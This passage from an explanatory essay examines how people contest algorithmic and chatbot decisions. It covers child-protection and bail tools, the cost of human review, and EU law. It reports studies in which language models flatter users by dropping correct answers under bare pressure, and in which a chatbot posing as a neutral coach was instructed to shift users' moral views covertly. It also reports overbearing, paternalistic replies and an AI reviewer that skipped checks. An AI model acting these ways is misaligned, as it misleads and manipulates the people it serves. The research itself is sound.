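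In Allegheny, the need for a supervisor's approval probably added to the pressure. In interviews reported in the county's review, some call workers said they felt pressured to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. This may be one reason so many wrongly flagged families still faced an investigation.

### What did the person know that the machine did not?

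The call workers and the bail judges were in very different situations, though their overrides seem to have had opposite effects. The Allegheny tool had malfunctioned, and workers could open the records it had misread. They also spoke to the person making the report, and spent about half an hour on average handling each call. The bail algorithm was working as intended. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from the report that displayed the recommendation, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Most of what they knew beyond the algorithm's inputs came from that report, and they often gave weight to the wrong parts of it.

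The two studies also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working algorithm, while De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly examined whether call workers moved towards the score that a working tool would have shown. The call workers might look less impressive if someone tested whether overriding correct scores had helped children.

Doctors often know more about a patient than a guideline can include, and Angelova and colleagues cite research in which radiologists benefited from an algorithm's predictions only when they also had contextual information. But the atrial fibrillation study suggests that this extra knowledge often doesn't improve doctors' decisions. The better and worse bail judges had the same reports but used the information in them differently.

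A triage officer could be in either position. If she calls the bus company and learns that patient A has retired, she is like a call worker with the correct file open. If she thinks patient B looks stronger than the score implies, she is closer to the bail judges. Her impression may be informative, but she would need to know how often such impressions have been right before using one to decide who gets the bed.

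None of this information shows how much a value should count. The Allegheny worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term came closest to raising that question. The worker may have meant that old sentences don't help predict harm to children, which the county can check against its records. Or the worker may have meant that parents shouldn't have to answer indefinitely for a sentence they have already served. Years of working with families may give a call worker good reasons for the second view, but the county can't decide whether to adopt it by looking at data on what later happened to the children.

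## What happens when a user argues with a chatbot's moral advice?

If a chatbot tells the daughter that it would be selfish to press the hospital for a bed for her mother, she can type an objection and get a reply in seconds. This is the easiest way to contest a recommendation, but it corrects errors only if good objections change the answer more often than bad ones do. The model may change its answer in response to a bad objection or persuade her to drop a good one. The first failure is a form of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the merits.

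### How much does a concession reveal?

The clearest measurements come from factual questions. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. For each model, the researchers picked questions on which another model had given a different answer, so that the first model was wrong about half the time. They then presented the rival answer to the first model in several ways. In one, a user asserted it without giving reasons ("The answer should be C"). In another, the user gave a full argument for it. In a third, the model compared the two answers side by side, with no user objecting.

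| How the model met the rival answer | Adopted it when it was right | Adopted it when it was wrong | Chance that an adopted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's bare assertion | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| User's full argument | 66% | 45% | 59% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 56% | 31% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that half of all rival answers are right. A user who merely insisted would usually get her way, but she would learn almost nothing about whether she was right, because the model's agreement would raise the chance only from 50% to 55%. Kim and Khashabi suggest that someone who wants to correct a model should open a new session and ask it to evaluate the disagreement.

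### Pressure without reasons

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) took 2,000 items from ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios with labelled answers, and turned each into a choice between A and B. After recording a model's answer, they asked again with a note above the question. The note claimed, without giving reasons, that leading experts or nearly everyone had chosen a particular option.

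On average, nine models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers when the note pointed towards the benchmark's answer, and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones when it pointed away. The same models did better on factual questions, correcting 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandoning 31.8% of their right ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad, which they call "directional blindness".

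The figures don't establish that, because the models' first answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guesses would. If the "right" answers had been assigned by coin toss, a model's right and wrong answers would be two random halves of all its answers, and any kind of pressure would change about the same share of each, whether the model was morally wise or foolish.

The results on factual questions support this reading. Models with more correct first answers were also more selective about which pressure they followed. The two least accurate models, with 53% and 58% of their first answers right, followed good and bad pressure about equally. A model that starts near chance on moral questions would probably do the same.

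Kim and Flanigan checked whether ambiguous items explained the equal rates by looking only at questions where at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer. The rates were still equal. But the counts for those questions imply that the shared answer matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time, so the models agreed with one another more often than with the labels. They may have tended to pick the same letter, which would produce a match rate near 50% because the researchers had put the right answer at A exactly half the time. Rewriting the scenarios as A/B questions may also have blurred what the labels meant.

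The size of the effect is harder to dismiss, because the models changed more than a third of their moral answers in response to a note that contained no argument. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of its right answers, and the smaller GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised the rates at which they changed right and wrong answers to about 51% each. An instruction to judge independently of consensus lowered those rates to 16% and 17%, so the models kept more of their wrong answers as well as their right ones. All nine models are now old, and a note above a question differs from a user's reply. A better test would use moral questions on which the models start well above chance.

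### Near and distant objections

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) avoided the problem of labels by measuring only how far a model moves from its own first answer. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others, each with a seven-point scale between two options. They then presented each dilemma again, reminded the model of its answer, and added a short argument for a different point on the scale.

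When the argument was for a view one or two points away, the models moved 30–50% of the way towards it. When the view was at least four points away, they moved 7–24% of the way. The drop was significant in five of the eight models. For example, a model that starts at 5, leaning towards "acceptable", would move to between 4.4 and 4 after an argument for 3, and to between 4.7 and 4 after an argument for 1. So the models still responded to distant views. At the top of both ranges, the model in this example would move by about one point, which is half of the gap to 3 but only a quarter of the gap to 1.

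The researchers checked whether the arguments for distant views were simply worse by adjusting for how persuasive another model had rated each argument, and the pattern largely remained. It mostly disappeared on factual questions, though they tested only 17. People also tend to accept views close to their own and reject distant ones, and models may have learned this from human writing. Wang and Koch point out that it isn't justified as a way of finding the truth, because a view's distance from one's own doesn't make it more likely to be wrong. A chatbot may therefore give in too easily to a user who thinks it has made a small misjudgment, and change its answer far too little for one who thinks it has the whole matter backwards.

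Whether a model changes its answer also depends on whom the opposing position is attributed to. In a second experiment, the researchers presented a position the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer that position in 91% of cases when it was described as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was described as the user's, and 17% when it was described as another AI's. The five newer models came to prefer a position described as their own in 12–42% of cases. Most of the effect came from the word "your". After a model switched, the researchers argued for its original answer, but in seven of the eight models 26–47% of the switches persisted. A user who misquotes a chatbot's earlier advice could therefore change its answer by accident, and correcting herself may not change it back.

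The study used short generated arguments rather than conversations, and there was no right answer for the models to return to. It can show that models yield for poor reasons, but not how often they yield for good ones.

### The same story, told differently

When a chatbot changes its verdict after a user objects, the objection may not be the cause. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged who was at fault, first from the original post and then from versions that told the same story differently.

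When the models were asked the same question three times, they gave inconsistent verdicts in 4–13% of cases, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than the variation from repetition alone. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, and third-person retellings had a larger effect than first-person ones. A daughter who described "a woman whose mother needs a bed" could get a different verdict from one who wrote about herself, even though the conflict was the same.

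The models sometimes judged narrators more harshly for defending themselves. One man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such lines slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator. Blaming him because he sounded confident is the reverse of sycophancy and no better, since his confidence was not evidence of how he had treated her.

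The format of the question had the largest effect. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. When the models received only the story, with no instruction to choose a verdict, the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model sorted these replies into categories, which adds some error, but the fall is large. People usually ask chatbots for advice in this open-ended way.

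*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a similar gap in seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that judged a person's conduct wrong in an independent evaluation often left that judgment out of their replies to the person. The user then has no criticism to contest. This would happen if the chatbot judged that the daughter was about to treat another family unfairly but told her only that she was under terrible strain.

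Because verdicts vary so much, an experiment on objections needs a control. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) places a verdict in the model's earlier turn, then has the user either question it or add a neutral line before asking for a final answer. The neutral line serves as the control, since any change after it can't be a response to pressure. Someone arguing with a chatbot sees only one conversation, so they can't make this comparison.

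### Current models and their developers' aims

Most of these studies used models that their developers have since replaced. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. It measured sycophancy in general, not specifically on moral questions. In the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, the models' failure rates ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%, and five of the eight failed in roughly half or more. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%.

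A standing instruction to put accuracy first reduced every model's rate, including Astra's, which fell to 3.1%. But failure rates on a separate set of 110 conversations rose for every model, from 0.9% to 15.5% for Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *FIGS* calls this a "paternalism trap", because an instruction that makes a model less likely to give in to users can also make it overbearing.

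*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that rewarding a model for moral arguments it judged to be good can make its verdicts more consistent without improving its moral judgment. A chatbot that never changes its verdict would pass a test for sycophancy, but it would be useless to a user who had spotted a mistake.

Models sometimes respond to an objection by repeating their advice or deferring to someone else, rather than by agreeing with the objection or refuting it. In an example from *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a simulated user wants to stop worrying about what other people think. GPT-4o recommends considering others and, when the user objects repeatedly, repeats the same abstract advice without addressing his situation. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), simulated users challenged a model's first reply, and in 28.3% of the conversations about advice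 the model handed over authority on the question, often by recommending a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. Such a referral is sensible for a question about a drug dose but less helpful for one about a broken promise, because no profession has comparable authority on that question.

Developers have published aims that cover both kinds of failure. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and should not steer users towards an agenda of its own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for honesty even when it is unwelcome. It also says Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, partly because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized influence on what they think. These aims are reasonable, but they leave the model to decide which objections should change its answer,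 and the experiments suggest that it often decides on the wrong grounds.

### When the chatbot argues back

The second failure is harder for the user to notice because it feels like learning something. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two well-known dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

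In the switch case, 32.3% of them crossed to the other side of the scale, and in the footbridge case, 36.9% did. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse in both cases, and less confident people were more likely to reverse in the switch case. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots made a significant difference. Older participants tended to reverse more often, but the difference was just short of significant. They also had far less experience with chatbots than the students they were compared with, so age may not be the cause.

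Nobody heard the same arguments from a person, so the result doesn't show that a machine is especially persuasive. There was also no comparison group that answered twice without hearing an argument in between. Someone who had chosen "somewhat appropriate" needed to move only one point to count as a reversal, and being asked again by an experimenter may have been enough for some. But the model argued against whichever side each person had taken, so its arguments can't have been moving people towards the truth in general.

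A chatbot's influence on a user's moral judgments can last after the conversation ends. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules, such as a rule against harming an innocent person, and another to reason from the total of good and bad consequences. In the first study, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before answering, and two weeks after that they answered alone again.

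Participants moved towards the principles of the chatbot version they had talked to. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. However, the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their answers. The ratings also can't show whether participants understood the reasons or only kept the conclusions, a distinction central to the debate about moral deference.

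A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that never talked to a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who had talked to the rule-based version relied more on rules. This greater reliance predicted less support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions, none of which the chatbot had discussed. These estimates cover only the influence through reliance on rules, not the overall difference in support between the groups. The consequence-based version had no such effect on policy views.

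In both studies, the researchers wrote the chatbot's principles and did not tell users to treat it as one side of a debate. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) went further. Its chatbot presented itself as a neutral ethics coach, but the researchers had instructed it to shift the user's rating of an immoral act within about five minutes. It was to do this through questions and comparisons, without ever asking for a change, and users can't object to an argument if they don't realise the chatbot is making one.

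These experiments show what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, but not how often an ordinary chatbot talks people out of sound views. Bare assertion was the most effective way to make a model give in, and people who found a question difficult were the easiest for a model to persuade. Still, if both results hold in everyday conversations, chatbots will tend to agree with confident users who are wrong and lead hesitant users to abandon correct views.

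### Objections that carry information

An objection is most useful when it adds a new fact. Suppose the hospital has asked families to report any change in a patient's condition, and the mother's breathing has got worse since the last assessment. If the daughter tells the chatbot this and it stops calling her selfish, the new answer makes sense, because she would now be passing on information the hospital wants. She can check whether the fact changed the answer by starting two new conversations, one with the fact included from the start and one without it. Because models often give different answers to the same question, she should ask each version more than once.

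The next best objection names a principle. "I owe my mother more than I owe a stranger" gives both her and the chatbot something to examine, while "You're being unfair to me" gives the chatbot only her displeasure to respond to. She can ask what the principle permits, which may include calling every morning but not exaggerating her mother's symptoms. She can also ask whether she would accept it from another daughter whose mother was competing for the same bed. She and the chatbot may still disagree, but she will know what they disagree about.

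The chatbot may endorse whatever principle she names. She could test its agreement by opening a separate conversation and arguing the opposite, that families should never press for special treatment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides of the same conflict in nearly half of cases. If the chatbot agrees with both arguments, she should ignore its agreement and look only at the reasons it gave.

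A second opinion is more useful the more independent it is. If the user starts a new session, the pressure she applied in the first one is gone, and she can present both positions without revealing which is hers. But she is still consulting the same model, with the same training. In another of Wang and Koch's experiments, a model debated three copies of itself whose positions the researchers had assigned. The weaker models lost confidence with each copy that disagreed, and some of the stronger ones gave way when all three did, although the number of copies on each side was not evidence for either position. A different company's model is somewhat more independent. The four models in the Reddit study gave the same verdict as one another about 71% of the time, but they may share mistakes that come from similar training data.

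Someone who knows the situation can supply facts that a chatbot lacks. A nurse on the ward could tell the daughter whether calls from families affect who gets a bed. If the hospital goes strictly by score, calling can correct her mother's record but can't move her mother ahead of anyone with a better claim, so the daughter has little reason to worry that calling is selfish.

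## What does human review cost, and when is it worth the cost?

A nurse who explains a bed allocation to a patient's daughter spends a few minutes that she could have spent caring for patients. Reviewing a triage score takes longer because a second physician has to read both patients' records and perhaps make a phone call, while they and other patients wait. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how many errors reviewers correct, how many sound recommendations they wrongly overturn, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

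### What a review uses up

Staff time is the easiest cost to count, and it can be large even when the reviewer only checks finished work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a finished version.

The affected person has to wait for the review to finish. A driver who contests a parking fine loses little by waiting a few weeks, but patients A and B both need the bed now, and either could die during a long review.

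Reviewers also reverse some sound recommendations, and the record of the bail judges suggests that they can do more harm than good this way.

Each review also takes attention from other cases. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for queues in which cases arrive at random:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × *v* × average time per case

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewers are busy, and *v* is larger when some cases take much longer than others. Suppose one physician reviews triage scores, a review takes her half an hour on average, and *v* is 1. If she is busy 60% of the time, the average wait before she starts a case is 45 minutes. If the hospital sends her 50% more cases, she is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to four and a half hours, although each review still takes half an hour on average.

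Bartolucci and Vivo also show mathematically that as the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should check fewer cases and check them less thoroughly. They did not observe reviewers at work, but if real reviewers behave this way, a hospital would get its weakest reviews in a pandemic, when the most patients are competing for beds.

### When a review pays

A review is worth its cost if

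*q* · *s* · *H* > (1 − *q*) · *f* · *W* + *K*

where *q* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of sound ones that they wrongly reverse. *H* is the harm of leaving an error uncorrected, *W* is the harm of a wrong reversal, and *K* is the cost of the review itself, including delay. The left side is the harm that an average review prevents. The right side is the harm it causes, plus its cost.

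Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see and wrongly reverse 4% of the correct recommendations. The hospital can review all 1,000 recommendations, or only the 100 that someone has contested, 30 of which are wrong.

| | No review | Review all 1,000 | Review 100 contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the cases reviewed | – | 50 | 30 |
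| Errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Sound recommendations spoiled | 0 | 38 | About 3 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 950 | 942 | 965 |

Reviewing every recommendation introduces more errors than it corrects. Reviewers catch most wrong recommendations and rarely spoil sound ones, but there are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, so reviewers have many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

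If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and reviews are free, review breaks even when *q* equals *f* / (*s* + *f*), which is 6.25% here. The value of *q* is below that for the full set of recommendations and far above it for the contested ones. If each review has a cost equal to 2% of the harm from a wrong decision, the break-even rate rises to about 9.4%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) expresses the same condition in terms of accuracy. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the cases under review. The paper tested this with simulated reviewers and a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Reviewers needed to be right about 93% of the time to improve on the model, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse. In the hospital example, reviewers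 would be right in 94% of all cases and the system in 95%, but on contested cases reviewers would be right 85% of the time and the system 70%. Reviewers can be most useful on contested cases, even though they are wrong more often there, because the system's accuracy falls further than theirs.

An uncorrected error and a wrong reversal are equally harmful when the choice is between patients A and B, because either one gives the bed to the wrong person. In child protection, leaving a child in danger may be much worse than investigating a family needlessly. If an uncorrected error were three times as harmful as a wrong reversal, reviewing all 1,000 recommendations would prevent 90 units of harm and cause 38, and free reviews would be worth doing at any error rate above about 2.2%. But someone has to make a moral judgment to set that ratio.

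Unequal harms are also a reason to review some recommendations more readily than others. Yu and colleagues assume that failing to predict a day when the water is too warm costs 100 times as much as a review, while a false alarm costs three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the water is safe is worth checking if there is more than a 1% chance that it is wrong. A prediction that the water is too warm is worth checking only if that chance exceeds 33%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for document-reading software and likewise concludes that a single confidence threshold won't suit every kind of entry. A child-protection agency could apply this by checking recommendations to dismiss a case more readily than recommendations to investigate.

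### Which cases should get a review?

Reviewing only contested cases works in the example because people contested 60% of the wrong recommendations but only about 7% of the sound ones. If they had objected at random, the 100 contested cases would have contained only five errors, and the reviewers would have corrected three of them while wrongly overturning about four sound recommendations.

The objections don't have to be very accurate, though. If reviews are free and the harms are equal, people need to be only about 1.3 times as likely to contest a wrong recommendation as a sound one. If a review costs 2% as much as a wrong decision, they need to be about twice as likely.

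These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers perform equally well on contested and uncontested cases, which may not be true. Reviewers could catch more errors if the objection contains a new fact, such as patient A's retirement, but they could also overturn more sound recommendations if they hear from B's eloquent brother and from nobody on A's side.

Selective review also corrects fewer errors, 18 of the 50 compared with 30 under universal review, and 20 of the remaining errors affect people who never objected. Some of those people won't have known there was anything to contest, and others will have been too ill or had nobody to speak for them. Suppose half of the 50 errors affect patients with a relative at hand and half affect patients without one. If 24 errors are contested in the first group and six in the second, reviewers will correct about 14 in the first and about four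 in the second. The hospital makes more right decisions overall, but most of the mistakes it corrects affect patients who have a relative at hand.

A hospital can have software choose which cases get a second human review, so that review doesn't depend on someone objecting. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard method or to one that used AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent high-risk exams to two radiologists and the rest to one. About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *ESR Essentials* describes another study in which reading a mammogram took about two and a half minutes with or without AI. Each second reading a clinic avoids therefore saves roughly that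 much time.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI method reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. The method also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, without a significant increase in false positives. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not significant. Because the software also helped radiologists interpret the images, the trial doesn't show the effect of using it only to choose cases for a second reading. Still, the results show that a clinic can drop most second readings without finding fewer cancers, at least when a person looks at every image.

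Whether human review is worth its cost depends heavily on how the software chooses which cases to send to a reviewer. In the river study, Yu and colleagues calculated the average daily cost of mistakes and reviews combined, counting each review as 1. A fully automatic rule that accounted for the different costs of mistakes averaged 0.596. An older rule that sent 75% of days to a reviewer averaged 1.244, about twice as much, while a rule that sent only the 31% of days on which the model was least confident averaged 0.416.

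A triage system could similarly request a review whenever one point separates two patients, or whenever the hospital's two permitted ranking methods would give the bed to different people. Both conditions apply to patients A and B. This would find close calls without anyone having to object, but it would miss an error in a patient's record large enough to make that patient seem the clear choice. The hospital would still need random checks to find such errors.

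### How long should a reviewer keep looking?

The rule above assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, but people catch more errors if they look for longer. Lijo's paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this trade-off between review time and errors caught with the search theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

In the model, a piece of work contains at most one error that matters. A reviewer has the same chance of finding it in each minute she spends looking, so the chance that she hasn't found it falls exponentially with time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but missing it leads to a loss of 600 minutes.

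Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. If there is still an error to find, another minute of checking finds it about one time in five, which makes that minute worth about 118 minutes on average. If there is no error, the minute is wasted. So the reviewer should continue as long as the chance of an undiscovered error is more than 1 in 118, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is

5 minutes × ln(*q* / 0.85%)

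where *q* is again the error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. That comes to about 1 minute when 1% of the work is wrong, 9 minutes at 5%, and 12 minutes at 10%. Because checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate, a system that makes ten times as many errors needs only about 11.5 more minutes of checking per item. If fewer than 0.85% of items contain an error, checking costs more than it saves.

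A careful reviewer checks until the remaining risk of error drops to a set level. If the system's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, she reaches that level sooner but misses just as many errors. The final decisions become more accurate only if checking gets easier, missed errors become more harmful relative to the value of her time, or the system's error rate falls below 0.85%.

The model also shows what happens when a reviewer trusts the system too much. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time, but one reviewer believes the figure is 1%. The averages per item, in minutes, would be:

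| | Knows the error rate is 10% | Believes it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and repairs | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Chance that an error gets through | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Later cost of missed errors | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total | 18.3 | 51.8 |

The trusting reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per item but takes 33.5 minutes more in total. A manager who measures only how quickly reviewers finish would reward the wrong reviewer. Excessive suspicion wastes much less time. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses about 7 minutes.

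Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. One of Anthropic's Claude models checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the model that the 3% figure was unverified made little difference. However, the model usually checked either everything or nothing, whereas the theory predicts a gradual increase. The instructions also told it what checking and missed errors would cost, so the results are weak evidence of how a physician would behave.

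In the model, reviewers never reverse sound work. Lijo acknowledges this assumption, which matters a lot for triage. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and each error loses 600 minutes. Without review, the average loss is 30 minutes per case, and the ideal amount of checking reduces the total to about 14. But if reviewers also reverse 4% of the sound recommendations, and each reversal loses 600 minutes, the total rises by about 23 minutes to 37, and the hospital would do better without review.

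Reviewers may also miss some errors no matter how long they check. An unfair weight in the point table would be one such error. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for these errors by including a minimum risk that review can't remove.

### Cheap reviews and real ones

An institution can make reviews cheaper by making them less thorough. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, examined internal documents from the health insurer Cigna and found that its doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Reviewing 300,000 requests takes 100 hours at that speed and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

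Cigna's PXDX algorithm flagged tests and treatments that didn't match the patient's diagnosis. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the files. Cigna called that description incorrect. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after patients had received care. Courts have not settled the dispute. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that a federal judge allowed part of a class action to go ahead because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care.

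The cost of ordinary review helps explain the design. Former executives said that refusing a claim after the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PXDX list would let it refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than a proper review would have cost. Having a doctor sign refusals in batches cost almost nothing, but the doctor was then very unlikely to catch an error.

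Much of the remaining burden fell on patients. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, who is himself a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor reversed the refusal about seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

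A better way to reduce the cost is to show the reviewer where the error might be. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. In the main version, AI flags possible errors and staff spend five minutes checking each flag, whether or not it is correct. The study compares using these checks alongside ordinary reviews with using ordinary reviews alone. Where both approaches reached the target for payment errors, ordinary reviews alone typically cost 8 times as much as the combination if each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if it took 10. The checking times are assumptions, but the combination was still much cheaper with the longest one.

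A second review can also be worth more if the reviewer looks for information the first one didn't have. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes appeals by sellers on a large shopping platform. When a second reviewer overturns a rejection, it is often because she checked something the first reviewer didn't, such as whether an invoice is genuine, and not because she reasoned better about the same documents. The paper also presents an AI system that could ask for missing evidence instead of guessing. It agreed with human experts 87.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a language model without these features. In a hospital, a two-minute call to the bus company about patient A's job may help more than having a second physician reread the file for half an hour.

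### Can moral harm be priced in minutes?

Lijo's 600 minutes could plausibly represent the work of correcting a wrong figure in a report, but the harm of wrongly denying someone an intensive-care bed is much harder to express in minutes of staff time.

Instead of setting that value, Lijo suggests calculating the value at which the decision would change. For example, if a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it is worth using only if preventing an error is worth less than 600 minutes. The same calculation works for the hospital's reviews. If each one takes half an hour, reviewing the 100 contested cases takes 3,000 minutes and produces about 15 more right decisions, or one for every 200 minutes. The hospital can then decide whether giving a bed to the right patient is worth 200 minutes of a physician's time, without having to put a value on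 a life. Almost everyone would agree that it is. Reviewing all 1,000 cases takes 500 hours and produces eight fewer right decisions, so it isn't worth doing, however much the hospital values a right decision.

This works well when the answer isn't close, but a total in minutes can hide who loses the time. The physician would probably have spent those 200 minutes on other patients, so the hospital is comparing one patient's interests with another's. A total also treats 600 people each waiting one extra minute as equivalent to one person losing ten hours. Many people would reject that, especially if the one person lost their life rather than ten hours.

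The rule also gives value only to reviews that change a decision. If Susienka is right that respect requires that a person understand what a decision means for the individual, a hearing can be worth having even when B still doesn't get the bed. A hospital could account for this by subtracting the value of the hearing from the cost of the review. But someone who thinks B has a right to a hearing would say that the hospital has to provide one, and that cost can affect only how it does so.

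The hospital can't do this calculation when people disagree about values. If B's brother objects that an address should never count, the dispute is about whether the recommendation is wrong, so the hospital has no error rate to put into the rule. It can still compare the time needed to settle the question once with the time needed to reopen it for every patient. If five people each spent eight hours reconsidering the point for a disadvantaged neighbourhood, that would be 2.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 recommendations. Reviewing the same objection separately would take half an hour per case, and different reviewers would probably reach different answers. However, a panel that meets next month would be too late for B, who needs a decision tonight.

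## What rights to contest exist in law, and what happens when people use them?

European law and the laws of a few American states let people demand a human review of some automated decisions, or an explanation of the machine's part in them. These laws cover decisions with significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan, a job or medical treatment. They mostly don't cover ordinary moral advice, such as a chatbot telling a user she is being selfish, because the advice doesn't decide anything about her.

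### Solely automated decisions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards. Organisations normally have a month to respond to a request, which may be soon enough for a loan applicant but is too late for someone who needs a bed tonight.

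Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a hospital can say that a human decided if a triage officer looks at the score before assigning the bed, even if she rarely departs from it. But under guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, token involvement doesn't count, and the human must have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed a gap in the right to contest automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA disclosed the person's score and its general method, but kept the weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted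 SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

The ruling matters for moral recommendations because its test is how much influence the advice has, not who formally decides. By the same reasoning, a triage score that officers almost always follow might count as a decision. But the case concerned credit, and it is unclear how far the ruling applies to a hospital that scores its own patients and has a physician review each case.

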